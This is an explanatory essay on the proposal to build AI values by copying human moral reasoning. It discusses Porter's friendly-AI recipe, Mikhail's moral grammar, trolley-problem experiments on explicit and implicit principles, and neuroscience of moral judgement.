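# Copying human ethical reasoning into AI, and telling implicit moral principles from errors

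## The proposal to copy how people reason about ethics

Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own must decide what it should aim at. One proposal is to study how the human brain forms and revises moral judgements, then reproduce that process in a machine. The proposal draws on moral philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Its central difficulty is that human moral judgement contains mistakes as well as principles, and the two can look alike to an observer.

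Mitchell Porter gave a short version of it on the discussion forum LessWrong (2010). In a thread called "Friendly AI Research and Taskification", which opened on 14 December of that year, the user multifoliaterose had complained that nobody had broken the problem of "Friendly AI" (an AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while it improves itself) into tasks on which a researcher could make a start. Porter answered that he found it easy to outline a recipe:

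1. Use cognitive neuroscience to find out what humans value and how they think about metaethics, that is, about what makes a moral claim correct.
2. Automate that metaethical thinking and apply it to the values from step 1, which yields an ideal of conduct relative to human beings.
3. Design a general-purpose AI and give it this ideal as its goal.

He acknowledged that some of the work might be very difficult, but all of it looked concrete to him. Steps 1 and 3 do read like research projects, however large, but Step 2 assumes that human thinking about ethics contains a usable method for improving human values, and that a machine could run it.

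Another participant objected that most people have confused beliefs about metaethics, so a machine built on those beliefs would inherit the confusion. Porter replied that he had meant the innate cognitive architecture people use to think about such questions, not the opinions they reach. He added that the rule for improving the values should come from that architecture too. In a later post, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, he said the plan came from his reading of Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

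The later post also gives the example of building an AI that is friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. Somebody would work out how the worm ranks outcomes or makes decisions, decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. Porter granted that humans are much harder and involve new factors, but he saw no fundamental difference. He seems to have dismissed the difference too quickly. People often disapprove of their own habits, which worms don't do, and somebody then has to decide whether to copy the habit or the disapproval.

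### Ethics, metaethics and two kinds of principle

Ethics is the study of what people ought to do, such as whether a doctor may lie to a patient or how much the rich owe the poor. Metaethics is the study of what ethical claims mean and what would make them correct or incorrect. One metaethical question is whether "lying is wrong" states a fact or expresses an attitude. People make metaethical judgements without any training in philosophy, for example when they end a quarrel about abortion with "well, that's just your opinion".

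Value specification means determining what an AI system should aim at. A designer can write the aim down or, as Porter did, define a process that produces it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the theory of keeping very capable systems in line with human interests. In the agenda introduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI called it vital to solve one form of the problem, "value learning".

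An explicit principle is a moral rule or standard that a person states and says they accept. An implicit principle guides a person's judgements although they do not, and perhaps cannot, state it. An error is a judgement that departs from the standard that ought to govern it, though people disagree about what determines that standard. Errors can be occasional slips or consistent patterns that last a lifetime.

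Suppose a woman says that distance does not matter morally. She is then asked whether she should save one child drowning nearby or two drowning far away, given the same effort and chance of success either way. She chooses the nearby child. Her judgement fits a different, implicit principle, that distance matters enough to outweigh a second life. Perhaps she is right that distance does not matter, and the thought of the nearby child simply overwhelms her. Or perhaps people do owe more to those nearby, and she picked up her stated principle without ever testing it. A machine that copied her judgement perfectly would also save the nearby child, but its makers would not know whether they had copied a moral insight or an error.

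Even the description of her implicit principle is a guess. Psychologists and philosophers call it "scope insensitivity" when people's empathy and willingness to help each individual shrink as the number of individuals grows. If this affected her, two children moved her hardly more than one would have, and a very slight preference for the nearer child was enough to decide her choice.

### Why not write down a moral theory?

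*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a story to illustrate how programming an AI with moral philosophers' best theory, instead of copying how people reason, could end in disaster. An all-powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect one consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce to the letter throughout the universe forever. If given the theory that only pleasure counts, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind capable of pleasure, each in an endless loop, and it painlessly kills everybody if the theory is that suffering is what matters. Lists of rules do no better, because rules conflict or leave cases out. For example, a rule against harming humans gives no guidance when every available action harms someone.

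The story shows that the theories are risky, but it is weaker evidence that all theories fail. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged this and listed about a dozen theories they had no space to examine, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and contractarian theories. The assumption that the genie would take instructions literally is also less natural than it was in 2012, because language models can now handle loosely worded instructions. But after more than two thousand years, philosophers still have no consensus on how to tell right from wrong, and each refinement of a theory attracts a new counterexample.

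A counterexample to an ethical theory relies on the reader's own judgement. The reader recoils from a universe full of tiny happy minds and concludes that the theory has gone wrong somewhere. Since the reader's judgement is already the test of the theory, this suggests copying that judgement into AI instead of using a theory.

People often do not know what they value, which is a problem for the alternative of simply asking them. Muehlhauser and Helm cited an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants looked at two photographed faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Very few participants noticed the switch, and those who missed it gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In another case, researchers showed the command "walk" to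 the right hemisphere of a patient whose two brain hemispheres no longer communicated. He got up and walked. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. He had answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the command.

Neither case is about morality, and the patient's brain was very unusual, so the cases are better evidence that people invent reasons than of how often they do so in ethics. They also do not show that the brain holds a tidier set of values beneath the invented reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm expected values to be "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify" in their neural form too. If they are right, this is a problem for step 1 of Porter's recipe, because reading values directly from the brain would give researchers a more accurate record that is still messy.

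Some people would rather use thought experiments to work out what "good" or "right" means, and have the AI do whatever the analysis picks out. *Why study the cognitive science of concepts?* described this as the common method among academic metaethicists and on LessWrong, and argued that findings about how human concepts work pose problems for it. A commenter on a related post, *Open Problems*, worried more specifically that a philosopher who only contemplates the word may end up giving it a new meaning, and suggested putting people into brain scanners and deriving mathematical models of moral terms from the data. This is close to Porter's step 1, but it comes with a doubt that he did not raise in his recipe, about whether the result from one sort of person, such as a rich Western atheist, would hold for everybody else.

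Copying human ethical reasoning also lets engineers begin before philosophers settle whether moral facts exist. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) compares what moral realists and antirealists can expect from a machine. Realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, can hope for an AI that detects moral facts people miss. Antirealists deny that such facts exist, so they can only expect a machine to simulate how people judge. Given the inputs, the simulation predicts the judgement people would make, human flaws included. Realists can build it too, since it reproduces human psychology whether or not that psychology tracks any moral facts.

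The proposal's neutrality is limited because, as Frank and Klincewicz pointed out, the engineer still has to decide what a moral judgement is. Psychopaths can tell right from wrong but do not care. If a real moral judgement has to motivate the person who makes it, then a machine that only sorts actions into right and wrong has copied what a psychopath does. Frank and Klincewicz leaned towards the views that are easier to implement, which treat a moral judgement as a belief that need not motivate anyone, but they conceded that ease of implementation does not make up for getting morality wrong. The neutrality also covers only the copying. Anyone who wants to remove a flaw from the simulation has to say what makes it a flaw, and that requires taking a side in the dispute they had hoped to put off.

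### Verdicts, the process behind them, and the process of revision

"Copying human moral judgement" can mean at least three things. A builder might copy people's verdicts on particular cases. Or the builder might copy how people reach those verdicts, including what they notice in a case, how they weigh it and what they feel about it. A more ambitious builder would copy how people revise their way of judging, as when someone realises that she has been harder on strangers than on friends and tries to stop.

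In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky distinguished a person's moral verdicts from the process that produces them. He thought of morality as a compact specification that unfolds into verdicts, in the way that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only six states and two symbols can print more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts. Suppose Bob thinks abortion is wrong and falsely believes that a fetus is aware of the outside world. The same specification might give another answer once he learns the truth, so Bob can be wrong about his own morality. He could not be wrong about it if his morality were just a flat list of his verdicts. An AI that copied his verdicts would therefore keep the mistake, while one that copied the process might correct it when given better information.

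The same verdicts can also come from quite different processes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a large language model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that their internal processes resemble the reasoning they display. Researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations.

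Most tests have still looked at verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, criticised its focus on predicting verdicts, and proposed scoring models on how they reach a verdict, for example on whether they pick out the morally relevant features of a case and notice when they need more information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the aim of such work as measuring moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, whereas older tests measured only moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers.

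Competence in this sense means having good reasons, whereas a faithful copy of a person has that person's reasons, good or bad. If the woman in the drowning case was moved by something irrelevant, an accurate copy of her process should fail the test at that point.

Another drawback of copying only the judging process is that the copy stays fixed from the day it is made. A machine that copied the moral judgement of a slave-owner who saw nothing wrong with slavery would keep judging slavery acceptable. Muehlhauser and Helm counted avoiding this as a merit of extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value after learning more, reasoning better and correcting mistakes. Extrapolation needs a model of how people revise their judgements, and a copy of Porter's "metaethical thought" could supply one. In the drowning case, such a copy would predict what the woman does when someone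 points out the clash. She might drop the remark about distance, or she might decide that she ought to have saved the two. Either way, the copy would predict only how she changes her judgements, not whether the change would be an improvement.

Copying the entire brain would capture all of this at once. In the 2010 thread, Multifoliaterose favoured something close to this, a stable emulation of some trusted, intelligent and well-meaning person. Porter objected in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that nonhuman AI would most likely exist before anyone had the hardware and neuroscience to emulate a human brain. So far, nonhuman AI has come first, as he expected. A whole-brain copy would also include the person's errors, and making it would not require anyone to identify them.

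### What any version of the proposal must do

Whoever wants to carry the proposal through, with brain scanners or by some other route, has to get past these points:

1. Choose the people to copy, and decide how to combine them where they disagree.
2. Establish which moral principles those people state and which ones they follow.
3. Find out how the brain produces moral judgements, and what people take themselves to be doing when they make them.
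4. Build the copy, either from a large stock of recorded judgements or by reconstructing the mechanisms, and check that it does more than repeat familiar answers.
5. Separate the principles in the copied judgements from the errors, and say what evidence could tell them apart.
6. Find a standard of correction, and explain why it should come from the person's own mind or from somewhere else.
7. Use that standard to decide which principle gives way when the one a person states and the one they follow conflict.
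8. Give the result to an AI as its goal and keep it there while the system changes. Every approach to value specification faces this step, and copying the human process does not make it any easier.

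## Moral principles people state and principles they only follow

If people judged cases by applying the principles they state, someone copying human ethical reasoning into AI could collect those principles by interviewing people. Lawrence Kohlberg studied children's moral development by asking them for their reasons, and psychologists in his tradition assumed that people do judge this way. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested this assumption in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* and found that it may hold for one common principle but probably fails for another.

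Most English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", though few could state the rule that puts size before colour. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared a person's sense of justice to this sense of what is grammatical. A linguist describes that sense by finding principles that sort sentences the way a native speaker does, and these may go far beyond any rule the speaker could state. Rawls thought the principles behind moral judgement might also go well beyond everyday moral sayings.

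The legal scholar John Mikhail built a research programme on the comparison and outlined it in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). He distinguishes operative principles, which generate a person's judgements, from express principles, which the person states when explaining them. Express principles are the same as explicit principles, but an operative principle is implicit only if the person does not also state it. Someone who says lying is wrong and condemns a lie for that reason has a principle that is both operative and express.

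### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail's standard example is a pair of "trolley problems", stories in which a runaway train is about to kill several men. In Bystander, someone can throw a switch that turns the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, someone can throw a man off a bridge into the train's path, so that his body stops it. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, reports an early experiment with 40 participants, who were far more willing to permit throwing the switch than throwing the man. Several were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

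On Mikhail's account, a reader unconsciously turns the story into a diagram of acts and then applies rules to the diagram. The steps go roughly like this:

1. Put the events in order. In Bystander, the agent throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man and he dies. In Footbridge, the agent takes hold of the man and throws him, the train hits him, the others are safe, and he dies.
2. Describe the consequences as things the agent does, such as "causing the train to hit the man" and "preventing the train from killing the men".
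3. Pick out the harms and classify them as a lawyer would. Harmful contact with someone who has not agreed to it is battery, and killing him is homicide.
4. Sort the acts into an end, the means to it, and side effects. The story may never mention what the agent wants, so the reader has to supply it. In both cases the natural guess is that the agent wants to save the men on the track.
5. Apply two rules. One prohibits intentional battery. The other, the principle of double effect, may allow a harm that is only a foreseen side effect of pursuing a greater good, but not a harm that serves as the means.

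In Bystander, the train hitting the man is a side effect, because turning the train would save the others even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, the agent commits battery three times, by touching the man, throwing him and causing the train to hit him, and each battery is a means of saving the others. The verdict is therefore "permissible" for Bystander and "impermissible" for Footbridge.

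The man's death is a side effect in both diagrams. Whoever throws him off the bridge needs his body in the train's way but doesn't need him to die. So the rule that separates the cases is about battery rather than killing, and most people would not mention battery if asked what is wrong with throwing a man under a train.

This account should appeal to anyone trying to copy human ethical reasoning into AI, because a programmer could write down most of the steps. It also changes the order of work in Porter's recipe, which began with cognitive neuroscience. Mikhail follows David Marr, a vision scientist who held that researchers should be very careful about inferring a mental procedure from the brain until they know what problem the procedure solves. For morality, that means working out the rules from people's judgements before looking for them in neurons.

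Bystander and Footbridge are poor evidence for these rules, though. Footbridge also involves touching the victim, and it endangers a man who was safe on a bridge. Either difference could produce the same verdicts. To find out which principle people follow, and whether they can state it, researchers need cases that differ in only one respect.

### What people can explain

Cushman and colleagues wrote 18 such pairs, six for each of three principles. The action principle is that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. The intention principle, which is close to the doctrine of double effect, is that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle is that harming someone by touching them is worse than causing the same harm without touching them.

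One of their characters, Evan, pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Three other stories each change one thing:

- Jeff lets the man drop by not pulling a lever (action principle).
- Frank pushes the man with his own hands (contact principle).
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and it also happens to drop a man in front of it there (intention principle).

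The 332 participants, volunteers on a website, rated each act or omission from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). Their average age was 37, most came from the United States, Canada or Britain, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. In all 18 pairs, they gave harsher ratings on average to the case they were predicted to judge more harshly, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed participants pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain the difference in their ratings. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the cases that could account for the ratings.

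| Share of 526 explanations | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Now saw no moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or claimed a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

An explanation could fall into more than one row. The action principle is explicit for most of these people, and the intention principle is mostly implicit. Many people could identify the contact principle, but some of them would not defend it. One participant admitted to having perhaps been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive" and now found that view hard to justify. Cushman and colleagues suspect that people judged by contact without noticing, worked out afterwards that they had done so, and found it unconvincing as a reason.

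People gave these explanations after making their judgements, so some of the 81% may have discovered the action principle only when asked to explain. Cushman and colleagues concede that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it.

The low figure for intention could also reflect arbitrary ratings. In four of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Someone who gave a 3 to one story and a 4 to the other on a whim has no principle to report. Cushman and colleagues repeated their analysis while allowing for the size of the rating difference, and the three principles still differed. This makes arbitrary ratings less likely to be the full explanation, although the check is not very powerful with only 18 pairs.

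Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used fewer stories and many more people, about 5,000 visitors to the same website. Counting only the first story each person read, 89% allowed a passenger to turn a train away from five people and towards one, and 11% allowed a man to shove someone off a footbridge. The researchers then asked participants who had permitted the turn and forbidden the shove to explain why. They discarded 267 of the 597 answers because these were blank or added something to the story, for example that the men on the track were reckless. Of the remaining 330, 70% identified no factual difference between the cases. Among participants who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of everyone else.

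The 70% figure depends on strict marking. Some participants said that turning the train saves more lives and that shoving a man is wrong because killing is wrong. Hauser and colleagues marked this answer as insufficient because turning the train also kills someone, and the participants had not reconciled the two thoughts. But the answer could be an accurate report from a person who weighs two considerations and finds a different one stronger in each case. Someone copying human ethical reasoning into AI would want to keep that answer because it describes a process, even though it fails as a justification.

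A second pair of stories isolated double effect. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that diverts a train onto a side track with one man on it. The man's body stops the train in Ned's story, while in Oscar's a heavy object behind the man stops it. Again counting only first answers, 56% said Ned was permitted to throw the switch and 72% said Oscar was. Nobody touches anyone in either story, so physical contact cannot explain the gap.

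To get explanations for this pair, Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had seen only one of the two stories and showed them the other, an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. Only 23 of their explanations were clear enough to use, and three of those were sufficient.

The sample is tiny, and the researchers had contacted only people whose earlier answer fitted the principle. Anyone who had changed their mind about diverting trains in 20 weeks would therefore look like a follower of double effect, and would naturally struggle to explain the difference between their answers. The 16-point gap between first answers does not have this problem, so the evidence that some people are sensitive to the distinction is much better than the evidence that they can't explain it.

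### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence that people cannot explain their moral judgements comes from Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding". People confidently condemn something, such as sex between a brother and sister, and then cannot give an adequate reason. Haidt took this to show that moral judgements come from emotional intuition and that people mostly use reasoning to defend them afterwards. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, count a dumbfounding study from 2000 among the main reasons psychologists came to doubt that moral judgement is conscious reasoning.

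But the dumbfounded person does state the principle that siblings should not have sex with each other. Cushman, Young and Hauser objected in 2006 that Haidt had not shown that the pattern of judgements requires anything more complicated than this. Most of their own participants could say that they followed the rule that a harmful action is worse than a harmful omission, though they too might have been dumbfounded if asked why it is worse. A principle is implicit only if the person who follows it cannot say what it is, and being unable to defend it is not enough.

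Dumbfounding can also result from a disagreement about the story. If the experimenter insists that the siblings came to no harm and the participant doesn't believe it, the experimenter has ruled out her real reason. In the trolley experiments, too, people often cited facts that the stories lacked or even contradicted. Cushman and colleagues think participants invented many of these on the spot. As evidence, they point out that participants gave such explanations, or claimed a mistake, for 9% of the intention pairs they had judged and 5% of the action pairs, whereas ordinary mistakes should be equally common in both. The difference shows that careless clicking is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether participants invented an assumption afterward or had really made it while reading.

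Dumbfounding is therefore less of an obstacle to copying human ethical reasoning into an AI than it first seems, because an interviewer could record the rule about siblings even if people can't justify it. Whether a rule that nobody can defend should be included in the AI is a separate question.

### Rules and slips

Linguists have a way of separating a rule from a mistake. They call the knowledge that allows someone to speak a language her competence, and what she says or accepts on a particular occasion her performance. A tired speaker may say "the key to the cabinets are missing". On hearing it back she will probably correct it, and a linguist can explain what went wrong, since the plural "cabinets" came just before the verb. The slip belongs to her performance, and the rule that verbs agree with their subjects is part of her competence. (Unlike the "moral competence" that researchers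 test for in language models, competence in this sense carries no praise.)

*Universal moral grammar* adopts the distinction between the rules a person follows and the slips they make in applying them. If the distinction holds for morality, someone copying human ethical reasoning into AI could use it to keep the principles and drop the errors. They would need to specify the conditions under which a moral judgement reveals a person's rules, and to identify what causes slips without labelling every unwelcome judgement a slip. For the first requirement, Rawls relied on "considered judgements", which people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer.

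The Ned and Oscar stories show how hard it is to choose the conditions. When people met both stories in a single session, only 5.8% judged them differently, although the first answers had differed by 16 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues presume that seeing two such similar stories together led people to give the same answer twice. The comparison may have helped people notice that the difference does not matter, which would make their first reactions slips, or the wish to look consistent may have overridden a distinction they do draw. Being calm and informed does not decide between these explanations, because a participant could be both each time.

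*Joint Action at the Roots of Ethical Cognition* (Butterfill, 2025) also lists the order of the stories among the influences on trolley judgements, citing Schwitzgebel and Cushman's (2015) work on philosophers. The effect of order is a good candidate for a real error, since hardly anyone would claim that an act becomes worse because of the story someone heard before it. But to correct for it, anyone copying these judgements into AI still needs to know which order gives the right answer, or else has to average the two answers without knowing whether the result is right.

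Another test is to treat a judgement as a slip if the person disowns it, as the speaker does when she takes back her sentence. In the results of Cushman and colleagues, this test would discard the contact principle for the 13% of explanations in which people no longer saw a moral difference. It would discard the intention principle slightly more often, in 17%, which is awkward because a version of that principle is one of the two rules that Mikhail's grammar of the trolley cases is based on.

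The analogy fails more seriously when a whole community is wrong. It makes no sense to say that everybody in Lyon speaks the French of Lyon incorrectly, because the dialect is just the way its speakers talk, but people do say that entire societies were wrong about slavery. A slave-owner who calmly and consistently judged slavery acceptable was not making a slip, and an accurate account of his competence would include that judgement. The linguist's distinction could remove the effects of haste, fatigue and perhaps order, but it was not meant to find errors in the rules themselves.

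### Whether there is a principle behind the pattern

The experiments do not establish that an implicit principle is something inside a person. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" for any single factor that consistently changes people's judgements, and they state that they assume nothing about the mechanism. At least four kinds of mechanism could produce the same ratings, and the task of copying human ethical reasoning would be different for each.

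Mikhail's account suits a copier best. It holds that the mind contains unconscious moral rules with innate foundations. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* (2007) similarly claims that all humans have a moral faculty that judges acts by their causes and consequences. Supporters point out that children seem to know more about morality than anyone has taught them, and Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some of these patterns of judgement are in place by early childhood. If the foundations are shared, a copier could study a modest number of people and recover rules that hold for nearly everyone, perhaps with a few settings that vary between cultures, as word order varies between languages.

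The evidence for the shared part is thin. Every group in the study by Hauser and colleagues was more willing to turn the train than to shove the man. But all the participants read English, and of the 2,646 people in that comparison, 2,218 came from the United States and only 31 from Brazil and 24 from India. *Universal moral grammar* itself claims only "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty. In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) reviewed the arguments and found little evidence for the model of fixed principles with adjustable settings, but accepted that people learn some moral rules so easily that the brain is probably prepared to learn them.

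Cushman and Young (2011) explain the same patterns differently. They found that the differences between acting and omitting, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events in ways unrelated to morality. Their evidence suggests that moral judgements inherit the differences from these representations. If people see somebody who acts as more of a cause than somebody who stands by, a simple rule against causing harm would make killing seem worse than letting die, without a separate moral rule about omissions. Developers who copied human ethical reasoning on this basis would reproduce how people perceive causes and intentions, and might need to add very few moral rules. If people exaggerate the causal role of whoever acts, their representation of the event needs correcting, not their morality.

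People may also have learned their intuitions from experience. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has defended a version of this view in which people infer moral rules from examples. A child who hears adults scold people for breaking things, but almost never for failing to stop things from breaking, might reasonably conclude that the rule forbids only the act of breaking them. Railton (2017) suggests that moral learning broadly like this could explain the puzzling answers to trolley problems. He also points out that "learning" implies success, since nobody learns what is false, so an intuition learned in this sense would deserve some trust.

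Greene (2017) is more cautious, arguing that good moral intuitions require representative data and training that rewards the right things. He thinks both conditions often fail. Groups with rival values may train their members to prefer their own side, and philosophers' strange hypothetical cases fall outside ordinary experience. If he is right, copying people's ethical reasoning requires a record of what they learned from as well as of what they judge. A person may have sensibly inferred a rule from a bad sample of examples, and no one could tell this from the rule alone.

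Butterfill goes furthest, because he denies that the fast processes behind moral intuitions encode principles at all. He starts from "norm-like patterns", patterns of behaviour that exist because people reward, punish or signal compliance in ways that together uphold them. He conjectures that feelings such as disgust, bitterness and social pain enable people to create these patterns. When somebody breaks a pattern, or is about to, the event is harder for an onlooker to process, which gives her a slight feeling that something is off. She also expects punishment or an unpleasant feeling, which leads her to interpret the oddness as wrongness. An observer may describe her as following a rule against whatever tends to set off those feelings, but she has no such rule.

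He calls part of this "wildly speculative" and acknowledges that the known effects of such feelings on moral judgement are small and vary from person to person. His case against inferring principles from trolley problems is stronger. He cites a 2012 review by Waldmann and colleagues that found many factors affect the answers, including forceful contact, how the story describes the victim and whether the agent is aboard the train. In addition, what looks like an aversion to killing may partly be a preference for doing nothing. An experimenter who varies one factor and sees the ratings change has found an influence, which may or may not be a moral principle.

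The woman who saved the nearby child, for instance, may not have been following a principle about distance. Butterfill mentions Nagel and Waldmann (2013), who found substantial evidence that distance itself may not affect moral intuitions. People usually have more in common with those nearby and can help them more effectively, and these differences produced the apparent effect of distance. The story gave both rescues an equal chance of success, but she may not have absorbed that, or she may have pictured the nearby child as one of her own community. If so, an engineer who gave the machine a rule about distance would have copied a principle she never followed.

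If no principle is encoded anywhere, an "implicit principle" is only an observer's summary of a pattern. Such a summary can still be useful. Astronomers predict a planet's orbit from an ellipse, even though nothing in the planet represents one. But an engineer who builds the summary into a machine gives it a rule that people don't have, and that rule may stop matching people's judgments as soon as circumstances change. On Butterfill's account, people's intuitions should shift when those around them start to punish and reward different things, but the machine would keep applying the old rule. To copy what people have, the engineer would need to reproduce their feelings, the way those feelings adjust to other people's reactions, and probably part of the social environment, including some of the people in it.

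It would also become harder to say what counts as a slip. A speaker who muddles her verbs breaks a rule she has. If the woman by the water has only feelings and a pattern that other people can see in them, an unusual choice departs only from her habits. She still has the principle she stated, that distance does not matter, because Butterfill's denial covers only the fast processes. That may be the only principle a copier could accuse her of breaking.

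## What brain and survey studies show about moral and metaethical judgement

People's ratings of trolley cases are compatible with several quite different accounts of the mental processes behind them. Porter's recipe for friendly AI relied on cognitive neuroscience to identify the processes people use when they value things and when they think about metaethics. After more than two decades of studying moral judgement, neuroscientists know many of the brain regions that contribute to it and roughly what some of those regions do. They know much less about metaethical thinking, for which most of the evidence comes from surveys.

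### Emotion and control

Joshua Greene's "dual-process" theory is the best-known account of how the brain handles moral dilemmas. On this theory, an automatic emotional response makes it feel wrong to push a man off a footbridge, while slower, controlled reasoning compares one death with five. In Footbridge, the emotional response usually determines the verdict. Throwing a switch in Bystander arouses less emotion, so most people judge by the number of deaths. Greene calls verdicts that favour the greater good "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. He calls verdicts that forbid the harm despite its benefits "deontological", after theories based on duties and rights.

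*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which roughly measures nerve cell activity through changes in blood oxygen. Nine students read 60 dilemmas in the scanner, and nine others later did the same with a partly revised set. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. A moral dilemma counted as "personal" if the proposed act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. Examples included pushing the man off the footbridge and cutting up one person to give his organs to five others. The other moral dilemmas, such as whether to turn the train or keep the money in a lost wallet, were classed as impersonal.

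Personal dilemmas produced more activity than other dilemmas in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second group, people also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one. Greene had predicted this delay, reasoning that people must overcome their emotional response to approve. But McGuire and colleagues (2009) later reanalysed the reaction times and found that the difference came from quick rejections in a few dilemmas where hardly anyone approved of the harm. Because those harms had little justification, the quick rejections aren't evidence of how people come to approve of a defensible sacrifice.

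Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, looked more closely at the personal dilemmas. In a difficult one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of hiding villagers unless someone smothers a crying baby, who would die with the others anyway. Difficult dilemmas like this one activated the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a region on the outer side of the frontal lobe involved in abstract reasoning and self-control. Several frontal and parietal areas were also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation. The reasoning might produce the verdict, or people might reach an uncomfortable verdict first and then go over it again.

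### Patients with brain damage

Studying people with brain damage offers a better test of cause and effect. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six adults with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which is on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. The patients had largely normal intelligence, but they showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, and their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures. The researchers gave them 50 scenarios and compared their answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the areas important for emotion.

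All three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios and to eight of the 21 personal ones. One of those eight involved abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which every vmPFC patient rejected. In the other 13 personal scenarios, including the crying baby, the patients' odds of approving the harm were about five times those of either comparison group. With only six patients, the difference from the healthy group barely reached statistical significance, but it went in the same direction in all 13 scenarios.

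Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on norms they could still state, which favour saving more people and forbid harming anyone. If so, the damage left their explicit principles intact but removed something that usually helps to settle conflicts between those principles. The result also limits what emotion can explain, because the patients did not need a normal emotional response to recognise that an act was wrong when there was no reason in its favour. They condemned the acts in the eight easy scenarios, which healthy raters had found just as emotionally charged as those in the 13 hard ones.

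Other patient groups show the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) cites studies of people with traumatic frontal injuries and of people with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes. Both groups were more likely than comparison groups to endorse the sacrifice in hard personal dilemmas.

This need not mean that they reasoned more. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) points out that a utilitarian answer could come from stronger control over an emotional response or from a weaker emotional response. Some evidence favours control. People with greater working memory capacity give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and a distracting task slows down those answers but not the others. By contrast, *Cold or calculating?* (2013) links the utilitarian answer to reduced activity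 in part of the cingulate cortex, which it interprets as a weaker aversion to harming people. One man may agonise before deciding to push the stranger, while another decides to push because the stranger's death barely bothers him. Most people would want an AI copied from the first man rather than the second, even though both reach the same verdict.

Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave a standard set of dilemmas to patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are important for memory and for imagining scenes. The patients approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people, and skin measurements showed more emotional arousal. One might have expected the reverse, since someone who can't picture the man falling from the bridge should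 find it easier to count lives. Perhaps these patients also struggled to picture the five deaths, but that is a guess. A theory with only an emotional process and a reasoning process would not have predicted the result.

### Fast and slow answers

If deontological judgements come from fast emotional responses and utilitarian ones from slow reasoning, then rushing people should make their judgements more deontological. Butterfill finds the behavioural evidence mixed. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found this effect, but Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found that extreme time pressure made deontological answers less likely.

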